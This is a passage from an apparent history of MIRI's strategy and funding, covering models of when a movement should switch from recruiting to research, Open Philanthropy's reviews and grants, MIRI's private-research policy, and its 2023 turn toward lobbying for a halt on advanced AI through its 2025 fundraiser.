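Ord gave one reason for starting research early for its own sake, which he called serial depth. Some work has to be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, and adding people does not shorten it much. If the theory of Friendly AI needed 20 years of one idea building on another, 148 people could not produce it in two. Ord was less certain of this than of his other points. His examples from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, though companies seldom have to invent a new branch of mathematics.

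His advice also depended on having plenty of time. He cited a recent survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. Someone who expected it within ten years would have had much less reason to wait for a clearer view.

Ord accepted that some early research could be worthwhile for its wider effects. It can show whether a danger is credible and give the subject enough academic standing to attract many more researchers. He also thought a movement would be extremely difficult to keep together if its subject stayed too abstract for long.

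Cotton-Barratt gave this exception more weight. He thought charities fighting poverty already had proven methods, so a shortage of direct work was not holding back their growth. Attention to existential risk, by contrast, was "substantially limited by a lack of credible direct work in the area". He concluded that doing such work and setting an agenda for more was one of the best ways to build that movement. But he also thought showing credible ways to help was probably more important than choosing the work with the biggest immediate effect. A research group that follows this advice will favour problems it can explain to outsiders, and may put off a harder problem that matters more.

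In *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, Peter Wildeford (2015), then known as Peter Hurford, offered GiveWell as an example of good work attracting support. He noted that the charity evaluator had put little into marketing, yet the quality of its research had attracted many donors, including a large foundation. Stefan Schubert, one of his readers, agreed that such work helps recruiters because people find it easier to understand, but he thought the benefit ran out quickly, since a recruiter needs only a few good examples. If he is right, a movement's first research papers may bring in many people and its fiftieth very few. The movement should then do some research early on, but it can't use recruitment to justify a large programme indefinitely.

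### Whether a movement can change direction

Everyone in the model switches from recruiting to research at year 10 without any trouble. Wildeford's post is mainly about why this switch might not happen. He used "meta" to mean work one step removed from doing good, such as persuading others to do it, and he feared that a movement could become very good at expanding and nothing else. As a student, he had joked about a "Club Club", whose members would meet only to discuss how to recruit more members.

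He also warned that long chains of recruitment break easily. He had helped to fund a plan in which an employee would find mentors, the mentors would advise student groups, the groups would recruit students, and the students would later give to charity. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the plan works only about a third of the time. The reward then has to be more than three times as large to make up for the risk.

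The institute's plan depended on a similar chain of conditions. Readers had to enjoy essays about reasoning, accept the argument about AI, be good at mathematics, want to do the research and find a place in a team.

Wildeford quoted Jeff Kaufman, another effective altruist, who said it was "not going to work" for a movement to grow for years and then turn itself into one designed for helping people. By then, Kaufman argued, its staff would be event organisers and fundraisers, and its members would be people who liked a movement focused on growth. Kaufman tried to divide his own effort equally between growth and direct work. Wildeford aimed to split his donations the same way, though he did not know whether 50 per cent was right.

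The model partly supports Kaufman, but it does not support an equal split. If a community must keep one division of effort for all 12 years, an equal split produces about 38, while the best split, about 80 per cent recruiting and 20 per cent research, produces about 60. So a movement that cannot change direction should do some research from the start, but spend most of its time recruiting if it has 12 years and can grow this fast.

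When a movement changes direction, only some of its members may be able to follow. In the original example, recruiting first still matches doing research throughout if one member in 25 can do the research at the end. The readership of a popular website can fall well short of even that share, and MIRI's 2013 workshops drew partly on people it had hardly known before.

Schubert thought people were generally biased against indirect work because its results are harder to see. He agreed that a movement must stop concentrating on growth at some point, but said the question was how to divide the next hour or dollar, and that Wage's point about haste should weigh heavily. Wildeford replied that effective altruists seemed to have the opposite bias and were far more excited by meta work than by GiveWell's recommended charities. Both may have been right about different groups of donors, since the supporters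 Muehlhauser described in 2012 were eager for research, while much of the movement around them wanted growth.

### Models with money

A movement also has money, which it can save, spend on research or use to recruit. In an unfinished draft, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, Sempere (2021) worked out the best long-run use of both money and people. He found that in almost every case, the labour a movement divides between recruiting and direct work eventually goes almost entirely to one of the two. He called this "asymptotic single-mindedness".

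When wages and the difficulty of recruiting stay constant, direct work takes over if

(i − δ) / η > g

Here i is the return on savings, δ is how much less the movement values the future each year (including the risk of losing everything), η is how quickly the benefits of extra direct work diminish, and g is how fast membership grows without recruitment. In one of Sempere's examples, i is 6 per cent, δ is 0.5 per cent and η is 1.1, which makes the left side 5 per cent. Membership shrinks by 5 per cent a year without recruitment, so direct work takes over.

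He noted that Phil Trammell, an economist who supervised the project, strongly suspected that g is negative in practice, because more people die or lose interest than join unprompted. A patient movement with good investments should then eventually concentrate on direct work. If membership grew by itself faster than the left side of the formula, nearly all the labour would go to movement-building.

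Sempere and Trammell later worked on a revised version together. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* found that a sufficiently patient movement's size approaches a constant if the returns to recruiting diminish in a reasonable way. Once its size levels off, the movement needs to recruit only enough people to replace those who leave.

These results fit a movement against poverty better than one that expects dangerous AI at some unknown date. They describe what happens eventually, which could be a long time away for a young movement. Sempere's draft also implies that a poor movement may have to put nearly all its money into recruiting at first, because the best amount to spend on recruiting does not depend on starting wealth. A small group might not be able to afford that amount. He was still working out what such a group should do when its money ran out, a problem the Singularity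 Institute had also faced.

### When nobody knows the date

Cook and Corlouer (2022) dealt directly with the unknown date in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They imagined one donor who controls all the money for reducing the risk from AGI and wants to maximise the chance that it turns out well. Each year the donor can save the money, spend it on research, or spend it on gaining influence over the people building AGI.

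The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparation increases. The first and last bits of preparation make little difference, while the middle makes a lot. The model weights the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year. A donor who waits may therefore have more money if AGI arrives late, but will be less prepared if it arrives early.

They concluded that donors should usually spend between 5 and 35 per cent of their capital each year, and estimated that donors were then spending at most 3 per cent. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best annual rate over the following eight years was about 30 per cent if AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2030, 12 per cent for 2040, and 10 per cent for 2050. For a hard problem, the rate rose to about 35 per cent with an early date and fell to roughly 5 per cent with a late one. A donor facing a hard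 problem with little time needs to spend quickly, but one with more time does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

In this model, movement-building counts partly as influence and partly as a way to raise more money, so a high rate of spending does not imply a high rate of research. Their second model is closer to the institute's choice. In it, a movement has resources that grow, such as people, skills and trust, and can "crunch" by using them up on direct work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. They guessed that the resources would grow by 40 per cent a year at first, slowing towards 20 per cent, and that only about 37 per cent of the direct work would still be useful two years later.

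On those assumptions, the movement should mostly keep growing. If the median date for AGI is 2030, it should use 5 to 10 per cent of its capacity each year for direct work, and if the median is 2040 or 2050, no more than about 3 per cent for now. The heaviest crunching begins only after the most likely date for AGI. Cook and Corlouer explained that the movement grows faster than the chance of AGI falls, so waiting is still worthwhile. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it disproved the model.

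This follows from the same logic as the zero in the first table. A movement that maximises its average result will accept being badly prepared in the most likely year if it can be very well prepared in later ones. Many donors would not accept that, and the answer depends on a growth rate that nobody can guarantee. The authors counted both models in favour of spending faster, but for the later dates the second model mainly supports waiting to do direct work.

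Tristan Cook, who supplied the numbers, wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more". The main model has around 40 of them and leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which the authors thought was probably its biggest weakness. Their estimate of the movement's wealth was soon wrong, because it included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. In a later addition, Cook treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain and found that the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, still above his estimate of what donors were spending.

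They also studied what happens if a donor gets a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close. If the donor could spend 10 per cent of the money in the last six months, the model's measure of success rose by 36 per cent. The possibility of a warning was also a reason to spend more beforehand, because they assumed that existing research and influence would make last-minute work more productive.

### How fast the institute could recruit researchers

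For the institute, the most important input is probably r, and its value depends on what counts as a recruit. A community that gains half a member for each year of recruiting should begin its research two years before the deadline. If it gains a tenth of a member, it should begin 10 years before, and if it gains one member for every 30 years of recruiting, it should begin 30 years before. Ord's experts in 2014 thought human-level AI was about 30 years away, so someone who believed the institute recruited researchers that slowly should have wanted it to start the research already.

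The rate was much higher for readers and small donors than for researchers. The institute had trouble finding people able to write even the papers it had promised in the 2010 Research Challenge, so more donors would have helped less than the growth of the movement suggested. If it could have hired Friendly AI researchers just by raising more money, the rate for donors would have been the relevant one, and it could have gone on recruiting supporters for years.

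Yudkowsky's essays had apparently produced no full-time researcher by 2011. There are two possible explanations, and both favour starting research earlier. Essays may have been a bad way to recruit researchers, in which case r was low and the lead time long. Or, as Carl Shulman suggested, suitable people existed but had no research team to join, in which case starting the research would itself have raised r. The events of 2013 fit Shulman's explanation better. MIRI had five full-time staff that year, and two workshop participants became full-time researchers the following April, or 0.4 per staff member. Two people are a very small sample, and earlier outreach may deserve some of the credit, but the rate is much higher than several years of essays had achieved.

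## 2015 to 2020: larger funders and research that donors could not read

Between 2014 and 2020, contributions to MIRI rose about sixfold, and research became its main product. The largest source of the new money was Open Philanthropy. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had advised donors in 2012 to give the institute nothing. During the same years, MIRI stopped sharing most of its new research with outsiders.

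### Public interest and income

Despite the publicity of 2014, contributions that year were slightly below those of 2013, when Jed McCaleb made his large gift. They rose by 28 per cent in 2015, when the kind of supporters MIRI already had still paid for most of its work. In a 2016 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI reported that its 2015 fundraisers had brought in $960,000, other donations $467,000 and grants only $167,000.

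The table's figures for contributions and spending come from tax filings collected by ProPublica, and its other figures come from MIRI and Open Philanthropy. From 2015 onward, contributions made up at least 95 per cent of MIRI's income.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Raised in public fundraisers | New Open Philanthropy grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.24 million | $0.95 million | $0.60 million | None |
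| 2015 | $1.58 million | $1.65 million | $0.96 million | None |
| 2016 | $2.28 million | $1.76 million | $0.59 million | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | $5.85 million | $2.12 million | $2.50 million | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2018 | $5.52 million | $3.66 million | $0.95 million | $0.15 million, restricted |
| 2019 | $4.55 million | $6.05 million | $0.60 million | $2.65 million over two years |
| 2020 | $7.63 million | $7.72 million | No winter fundraiser | $7.70 million over two years |

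Public interest also gave MIRI less reason to do outreach itself. MIRI (2016) welcomed signs that its subject was becoming mainstream, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research proposal from Google and the AI company OpenAI. The proposal led MIRI to spend less time on AI researchers in general and more on those it already knew at the leading companies, according to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

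### The 2016 review

*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a grant notice from Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, Good Ventures, dates MIRI's $500,000 grant to August 2016. Before the grant, Open Philanthropy had arranged the kind of examination that no small donor could afford.

MIRI submitted five recent papers and results to Open Philanthropy, which had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

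Two of the funder's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The advisers included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013, and Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then discussed it for a day.

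Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper won praise. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and this objection has become stronger since.

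Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of the review. It still gave $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own verdict. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI's staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they should be paid for it.

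Several of Open Philanthropy's other reasons concerned MIRI's effect on other people. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right goals when hardly anyone else was discussing it, and had helped other researchers and organisations, including CFAR, get started. Open Philanthropy also hoped a grant would increase the number of technical people interested in AI risk. A professional funder was therefore supporting MIRI partly for what it had done, and might still do, for the movement, four years after supporters had asked for less movement-building and more research.

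When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy warned that in two or three years it would be unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

### How other donors read the review

MIRI's annual fundraiser began a few weeks after the grant, with a basic target of $750,000. Four days before the end it had raised about $384,000, and a few regular donors were giving less than usual. Nate Soares, the executive director, said he would be concerned if these donors expected Open Philanthropy to pay for everything, or thought it wanted them to give less.

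Gregory Lewis, a commenter on the appeal, suggested a simpler explanation, that MIRI's supporters had become less enthusiastic because a respected organisation had examined it closely and come away with doubts. Lewis could accept an unusual research direction, since the field needed variety, but he was more worried about the quality of the work. If Dewey could not see its value after 100 hours, he wrote, blaming misunderstanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

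Soares blamed himself for much of the confusion. He had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he saw only an 8 per cent chance of outside reviewers calling one of the papers good, by which he meant that the papers were poor evidence about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had also declined to review the MIRI paper aimed most at academic readers. But Soares accepted that a cautious donor was right to wait for clearer results.

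The fundraiser ended at $589,248 from 251 donors, and gifts in November and December made up the shortfall. MIRI put its total for 2016 at $2.29 million. Without the grant, the total was $1.79 million, in the middle of the range MIRI had expected before Open Philanthropy gave anything. Either few or no donors withdrew because of the review, or others replaced those who did.

One new donor explained their decision to give in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*. They somewhat agreed with Open Philanthropy and did not fully endorse MIRI's research, but thought MIRI was improving and putting more emphasis on explaining its work well.

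Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman asked him to send the money to MIRI.

### The larger grants

The next grant, in October 2017, was for $3.75 million over three years. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had given Open Philanthropy a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's new method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now had better grounds for thinking the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

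Logical induction was one of the five results that MIRI submitted to Open Philanthropy in 2016. No outside academic reviewed it then, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for it to be kept confidential. Once a respected outsider could read the work, Open Philanthropy gave two and a half times as much per year. This is the clearest case in MIRI's history of technical research bringing in money because somebody could check it.

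MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy aimed to cover half of MIRI's budget, on the condition that MIRI raise the other half elsewhere. The funder usually avoided paying more than half of any organisation's costs, because a charity that depends on one source is fragile.

Open Philanthropy explained its later grants more briefly. In February 2019 it recommended a two-year grant, which reached $2,652,500 after an addition that November. It said it saw the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI much as before, and had set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee. It said the same of the $7,703,750 it gave in February 2020, the largest grant MIRI had received up to then. Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) put at roughly 60 per cent of its expected budgets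 for 2020 and 2021.

The funder did not cite a new technical review in these two cases, so its largest grants seem to have rested on committee members' general view of MIRI. Small donors usually gave on a general view of their own, although the committee members may have known much more. By then MIRI was publishing little that a reviewer could have read.

### Research kept private by default

MIRI first announced in April 2017 that it would keep a larger share of its research private, as a temporary measure for some exploratory projects. In November 2018, it made privacy its general policy. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

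Soares described the goal of the research as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Nobody could say precisely what it means for an AI to "aim" at something, and he doubted that engineers could control a powerful system while using such vague ideas. One new project was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the process of small repeated corrections engineers use to train neural networks. He hoped to find a method whose workings people could understand.

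His first argument for privacy was that such work might speed up dangerous AI. He compared two advances in mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors, which makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering machine-learning methods that can. A better understanding of AI could turn out like either one, and it might take years to find out which. MIRI could publish its work later, but could not take back an idea it had released.

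The second argument was that keeping research private would help the researchers. Some had noticed they were avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Soares also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from finding better ones.

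Soares stressed that MIRI did not intend its research as outreach. This was a change from 2013, when Muehlhauser had defended mathematical work partly because it attracted able people. Soares thought most safety research elsewhere already aimed to influence or build the field, so MIRI should work directly on the central problem. He also argued that machine-learning researchers began to take AI risk seriously only after the people warning about it had clarified their own thinking. On this view, research has to come before recruitment because serious people will not join a confused cause. His example, however, was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which could clarify other people's thinking only because Bostrom had published it. Soares accepted that MIRI would eventually have to publish its findings.

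He also listed the drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would have more trouble recruiting and getting useful criticism, and prospective donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.

Donors also lost a rough measure of MIRI's progress. MIRI had been predicting its progress in each research area on a scale from 1 to 5, then scoring the result. For 2016, it predicted a 3 in work on making AI tolerate errors and gave itself a 1. In MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the researcher Scott Garrabrant scored the public work below his predictions in three of five areas and level with them in the other two. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much it would disclose. MIRI had scored its own work, but the scores were close to what Wei Dai had requested in 2011.

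Donors who still wanted to give had to judge the people involved. They could ask whether Soares and Yudkowsky had been right before, whether they admitted mistakes, and whether trustworthy people who had seen the private work thought well of it. This favoured donors who knew the staff and left strangers with little evidence except reputation.

### What donors did next

Donations peaked in 2017, after MIRI announced its first private projects but before the general policy. That winter's fundraiser raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice its highest target, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). Much of the year's money came from people whose cryptocurrency had risen sharply in value. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970, and an earlier gift in Ethereum was worth $1.01 million.

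In 2018 the number of donors fell by 16 per cent, mainly because the number of new donors fell by 27 per cent. This pattern would fit a policy that put off new donors more than existing ones, but MIRI did not explain the general policy until late November, with most of the year over. The fundraiser that opened a few days later attracted 345 donors, almost as many as the year before. They gave $946,981, well above the basic target of $500,000 that MIRI (2018) had set but below its growth target of $1.2 million.

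The 2019 fundraiser did much worse, raising $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* says that several donors had mentioned the policy, either because they disagreed with it or because they could no longer compare MIRI with other charities. It also lists seven other possible causes of the shortfall, including low cryptocurrency prices, a change in American tax law and supporters leaving well-paid jobs to work on the problem themselves. Nobody gave more than $100,000 that winter, whereas Buterin's single gift in 2017 was larger than the 2019 total.

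The donors' own statements are therefore better evidence than the totals. Some supporters held back because they could not see the research, but their number and the size of their usual gifts are unknown.

Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger (2018), in *On MIRI's new research directions*, thought that keeping research closed by default was very bad for outreach and field-building. MIRI had accepted some of this drawback, since it was leaving outreach and field-building to others.

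Small donors had one easy substitute for a professional review, an annual comparison of AI safety organisations published by a volunteer. The *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) gave them a good reason to keep judging for themselves. It argued that the field's most important funder was probably better informed, but that the field's vitality should not depend on a single person. However, the volunteer worked largely from published research, and the next year's edition prominently made the same complaints about secrecy as MIRI's donors did.

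### Whether funders changed the research

Open Philanthropy had the most money and the best information, but there is little evidence that it changed the direction of MIRI's research. It wanted safety research to stay close to the latest machine learning. MIRI announced an agenda based on machine learning in May 2016, but this was three months before the grant, so the grant did not cause it. In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to projects meant to find an alternative to the standard training method. Open Philanthropy increased its grants even though this was almost the opposite of what it thought most promising.

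It made little effort to direct MIRI's work, and nearly all its money was for general support. The exception was $150,000 in 2018 to help skilled people retrain for work on AI safety. MIRI used this money to make grants worth $54,000 to two people that year. The small programme might not have existed without the restricted gift.

Smaller donors affected the pace and scale of the work. After the windfall of 2017, MIRI reported spending about $3.75 million in 2018, instead of the $2.8 million it had planned. Although MIRI was devoted to research, it spent much of the extra money on recruitment, now mainly for its own team, as well as on a better office and higher salaries. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018, which led to one full-time hire, four internships and about ten good prospects. Two years after setting a goal of around ten new researchers, MIRI had added eight.

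Donors complained about the secrecy, but MIRI was still keeping most of its research private at the end of 2020.

The best evidence that donors had influenced MIRI concerns the years before the policy. Soares wrote that MIRI had not adopted it years earlier because of its expected drawbacks, which included difficulty raising money and effects on recruitment and outside criticism. Fear of losing donors was therefore only part of the explanation. But while MIRI depended on people who wanted to see its work, it kept more of that work visible, even if nobody threatened to stop giving. The policy became workable because outreach now seemed less important and donors' generosity had helped make money less scarce.

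### The 2020 verdict

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep concentrating on it. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others began looking for something better.

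As late as December 2019, MIRI had reported steady progress while admitting disappointment with the concrete results. Donors could not read the research, so they could neither check the claim of progress nor help answer Soares's question about why the research had failed. Outside researchers might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, or they might have spent three years misunderstanding it, which Soares would probably have expected.

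MIRI's leaders publicly abandoned their own favourite project without any visible pressure from funders. They said the work was going too slowly for the time they thought remained before AGI. Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant to MIRI ten months earlier, so a lack of money did not force the decision. Donors who had relied on the leaders' honesty had some reason to feel vindicated, but those who had relied on their judgment about research did not.

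MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that $4.38 million of that year's support came from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another grantmaker), and about $1.1 million from everyone else. The share from these other donors had fallen from roughly 90 per cent in 2015 to about 17 per cent. MIRI held no winter fundraiser and told donors it would make its case to them when its plans were more solid.

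## 2021 to 2026: public outreach becomes the main work

MIRI began 2021 with plenty of money, a failed research programme and no new plan. Three years later it announced that its main work would be persuading governments and the public to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI.

### Why MIRI stopped counting on research

MIRI's staff spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting the older research on a smaller scale, and writing up their bleak views about AI. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

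MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, and Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the change in a mission and strategy update in early 2024. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers anywhere would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Most of its researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023 about when AGI would arrive, and their median answer was nine years. They also thought the field, including MIRI, had made little progress, and most of the work elsewhere seemed to them to avoid the hardest parts of the problem or assume them away.

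The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some staff even gloomier, because they were evidence that someone could build a dangerous AI with few new ideas. But the public reaction to such systems gave MIRI some hope. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and readers took it more seriously than MIRI had expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, warned of the danger in public. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader began by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

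MIRI had become more pessimistic about research and less so about politics, though it still did not expect politics to work. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

He put policy first. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff wrote that they hoped the halt would last "a very long time", so that the world could find some realistic way forward. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project if they later decided to. Communications came second, mainly to support policy. Research continued, but probably as a lower priority than either, and some of it would now serve policy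 and communications.

Yudkowsky and Soares had an even lower opinion of research. They thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter, for instance by copying minds into computers. If they are right, a halt alone would not be enough, because ordinary researchers would still be unable to solve the problem when they returned to it.

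### Three accounts of the institute's past

Bourgon presented the change as the latest of several. In his account, the institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003, focused on communities from about 2006 to 2012, and then pursued two research programmes, one after the other. He thought MIRI should drop a strategy that turned out to be wrong.

The institute has given donors different accounts of this history. In December 2012 it said that it had largely focused on movement-building for twelve years. In December 2025 it said that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research (MIRI, 2025), an account that omits the movement-building phase.

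Each version of the institute's history made its current change look better timed. In 2012 the institute wanted to show that it had finished preparing for research, and in 2025 that it had tried research thoroughly. This may not have been deliberate, since an appeal has room for only a sentence or two of history. But how long MIRI tried matters, because its pessimism about alignment rests partly on its own lack of success. By Bourgon's dates, alignment research was its main work for about eleven years, half as long as the 2025 appeal implies.

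### Outreach as the remedy

From 2006 to 2012 the institute used outreach to find a small number of people who could do the research and to raise the money to pay them. Later, according to Bourgon, it still mostly addressed technical people who might do relevant work. It now wanted to influence policymakers and anyone who might influence them, including AI researchers and the general public.

Unlike the Singularity Summit, the new outreach could be worth doing even if nobody joined or gave money because of it. A senator who reads MIRI's book and votes for a treaty has done what MIRI wanted, even if she never donates or does technical research.

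A campaign for a treaty also has to convince far more people than a recruiting campaign, which can reach a million people and succeed by finding ten outstanding mathematicians. Yudkowsky could have his recruits read several hundred essays on reasoning first. Few voters or legislators will read that much, so MIRI had to make its case in an interview or a short book.

In the growth model, recruiting stops being worthwhile as the deadline approaches, because new members have no time left to do research. A halt, by contrast, would postpone the deadline. The belief that AGI might be only a few years away is therefore a reason to stop recruiting researchers and start lobbying governments. A LessWrong reader made a similar case for persuasion in 2012.

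For these reasons the 2023 strategy was not a return to 2006, although MIRI revived some of its old methods. In 2026 its writers started AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that also covers jobs, privacy, robots and low-quality AI content. They wrote in *Announcing* (2026) that they hoped readers who came for those subjects would become more open to the long-term risks. Like the Sequences, this is indirect outreach, but readers no longer have to become better reasoners before hearing about AI.

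Partial success is less useful in lobbying for a halt than in recruiting. Half as many recruits can do perhaps half as much research, but a partial treaty may be worth very little. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) would prevent disaster. By that standard, a donor could fund years of outreach that raised public concern and still achieve nothing that mattered. The off switch is the closest thing to a useful intermediate result, and MIRI's technical AI governance programme, launched in 2024, has worked on it.

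### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. One of their central ideas is that engineers "grow" modern AI systems by training them rather than crafting their parts by hand, so nobody can reliably choose the goals a system ends up with.

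MIRI's staff had put a similar case on its website that February. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI will not stop improving at human level, that superintelligent systems are very likely to pursue goals, that these goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would therefore be lethal. It concluded that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. The institute's early writings had instead proposed Friendly AI as the way to avert it.

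In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), The New York Times described the book as a condensed version, for general readers, of Yudkowsky's long-standing message. The book reached number seven on the newspaper's nonfiction list. Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed it. Some reviewers called it essential reading, while others dismissed it. MIRI reported that the authors' interviews had received millions of views, and that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It also thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

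The book's place on the bestseller list is limited evidence of new interest, because it partly reflects how well an existing movement can organise its own members. In March 2026 MIRI (2026) thanked its community for helping the book and said that it might never have made the list without them. It asked supporters to do the same for *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which two of its staff appeared. The movement the institute began building in 2006 was therefore still useful to MIRI after it had stopped relying on it for mathematicians.

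That April, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety. The foundation found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and effects on human relationships. This suggests that MIRI had not yet made extinction a leading concern. The book may still have had an effect, since the ranking could have stayed the same if more people had become worried about everything.

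### The first appeal in six years

Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 allowed MIRI to go without a public fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. It could therefore change its main work without first finding out whether small donors approved. When it launched the 2025 fundraiser, it admitted that it did not know how many past funders would support communications and governance.

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million. The staff's median estimate for the 2026 budget was about $8 million. MIRI wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million at that rate, so it set a fundraising target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million of donations.

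| Planned spending in 2026 | Amount | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | $3.2 million | Communications, and some governance work |
| Operations | $2.6 million | Administration and the costs of running the organisation |
| Research | $2.3 million | Most of the governance work |

"Research" in this budget mostly meant studying how governments could stop AI development and check that others had stopped too. MIRI said it still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research but gave no figure. A supporter who remembered the 2012 appeal could easily have read the last line of the table as money for the theory of Friendly AI.

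The communications team had about seven full-time employees, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI planned to hire more, including someone to measure which messages and arguments worked. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute avoided ways to measure its own performance, and the communications team still needed someone to do this when it asked donors to fund its expansion.

About 350 donors gave $1.8 million to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). More than two-thirds of that arrived in the last week of the year. The full match brought the total to $3.4 million, making it MIRI's largest fundraiser, but this was only 57 per cent of the target. Without the match, the fundraiser raised less than the one in winter 2017.

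The results suggest that many old supporters accepted the new strategy. MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62 per cent of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors gave about half as much each. But nobody knows how many former donors saw the appeal and decided not to give. A bestseller and millions of views had not visibly increased the number of donors, which was almost the same as in the winters of 2017 and 2018 (though MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one). Low cryptocurrency prices may have reduced the total raised, as they had in 2019.

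Two large gifts then more than covered the shortfall. In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the target, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Counting both gifts with the fundraiser, the total was $16.3 million, of which these two donors gave 79 per cent and the 350 December donors 11 per cent. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but it had now roughly tripled its reserves and felt secure for the next few years.

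### A request for outputs and costs

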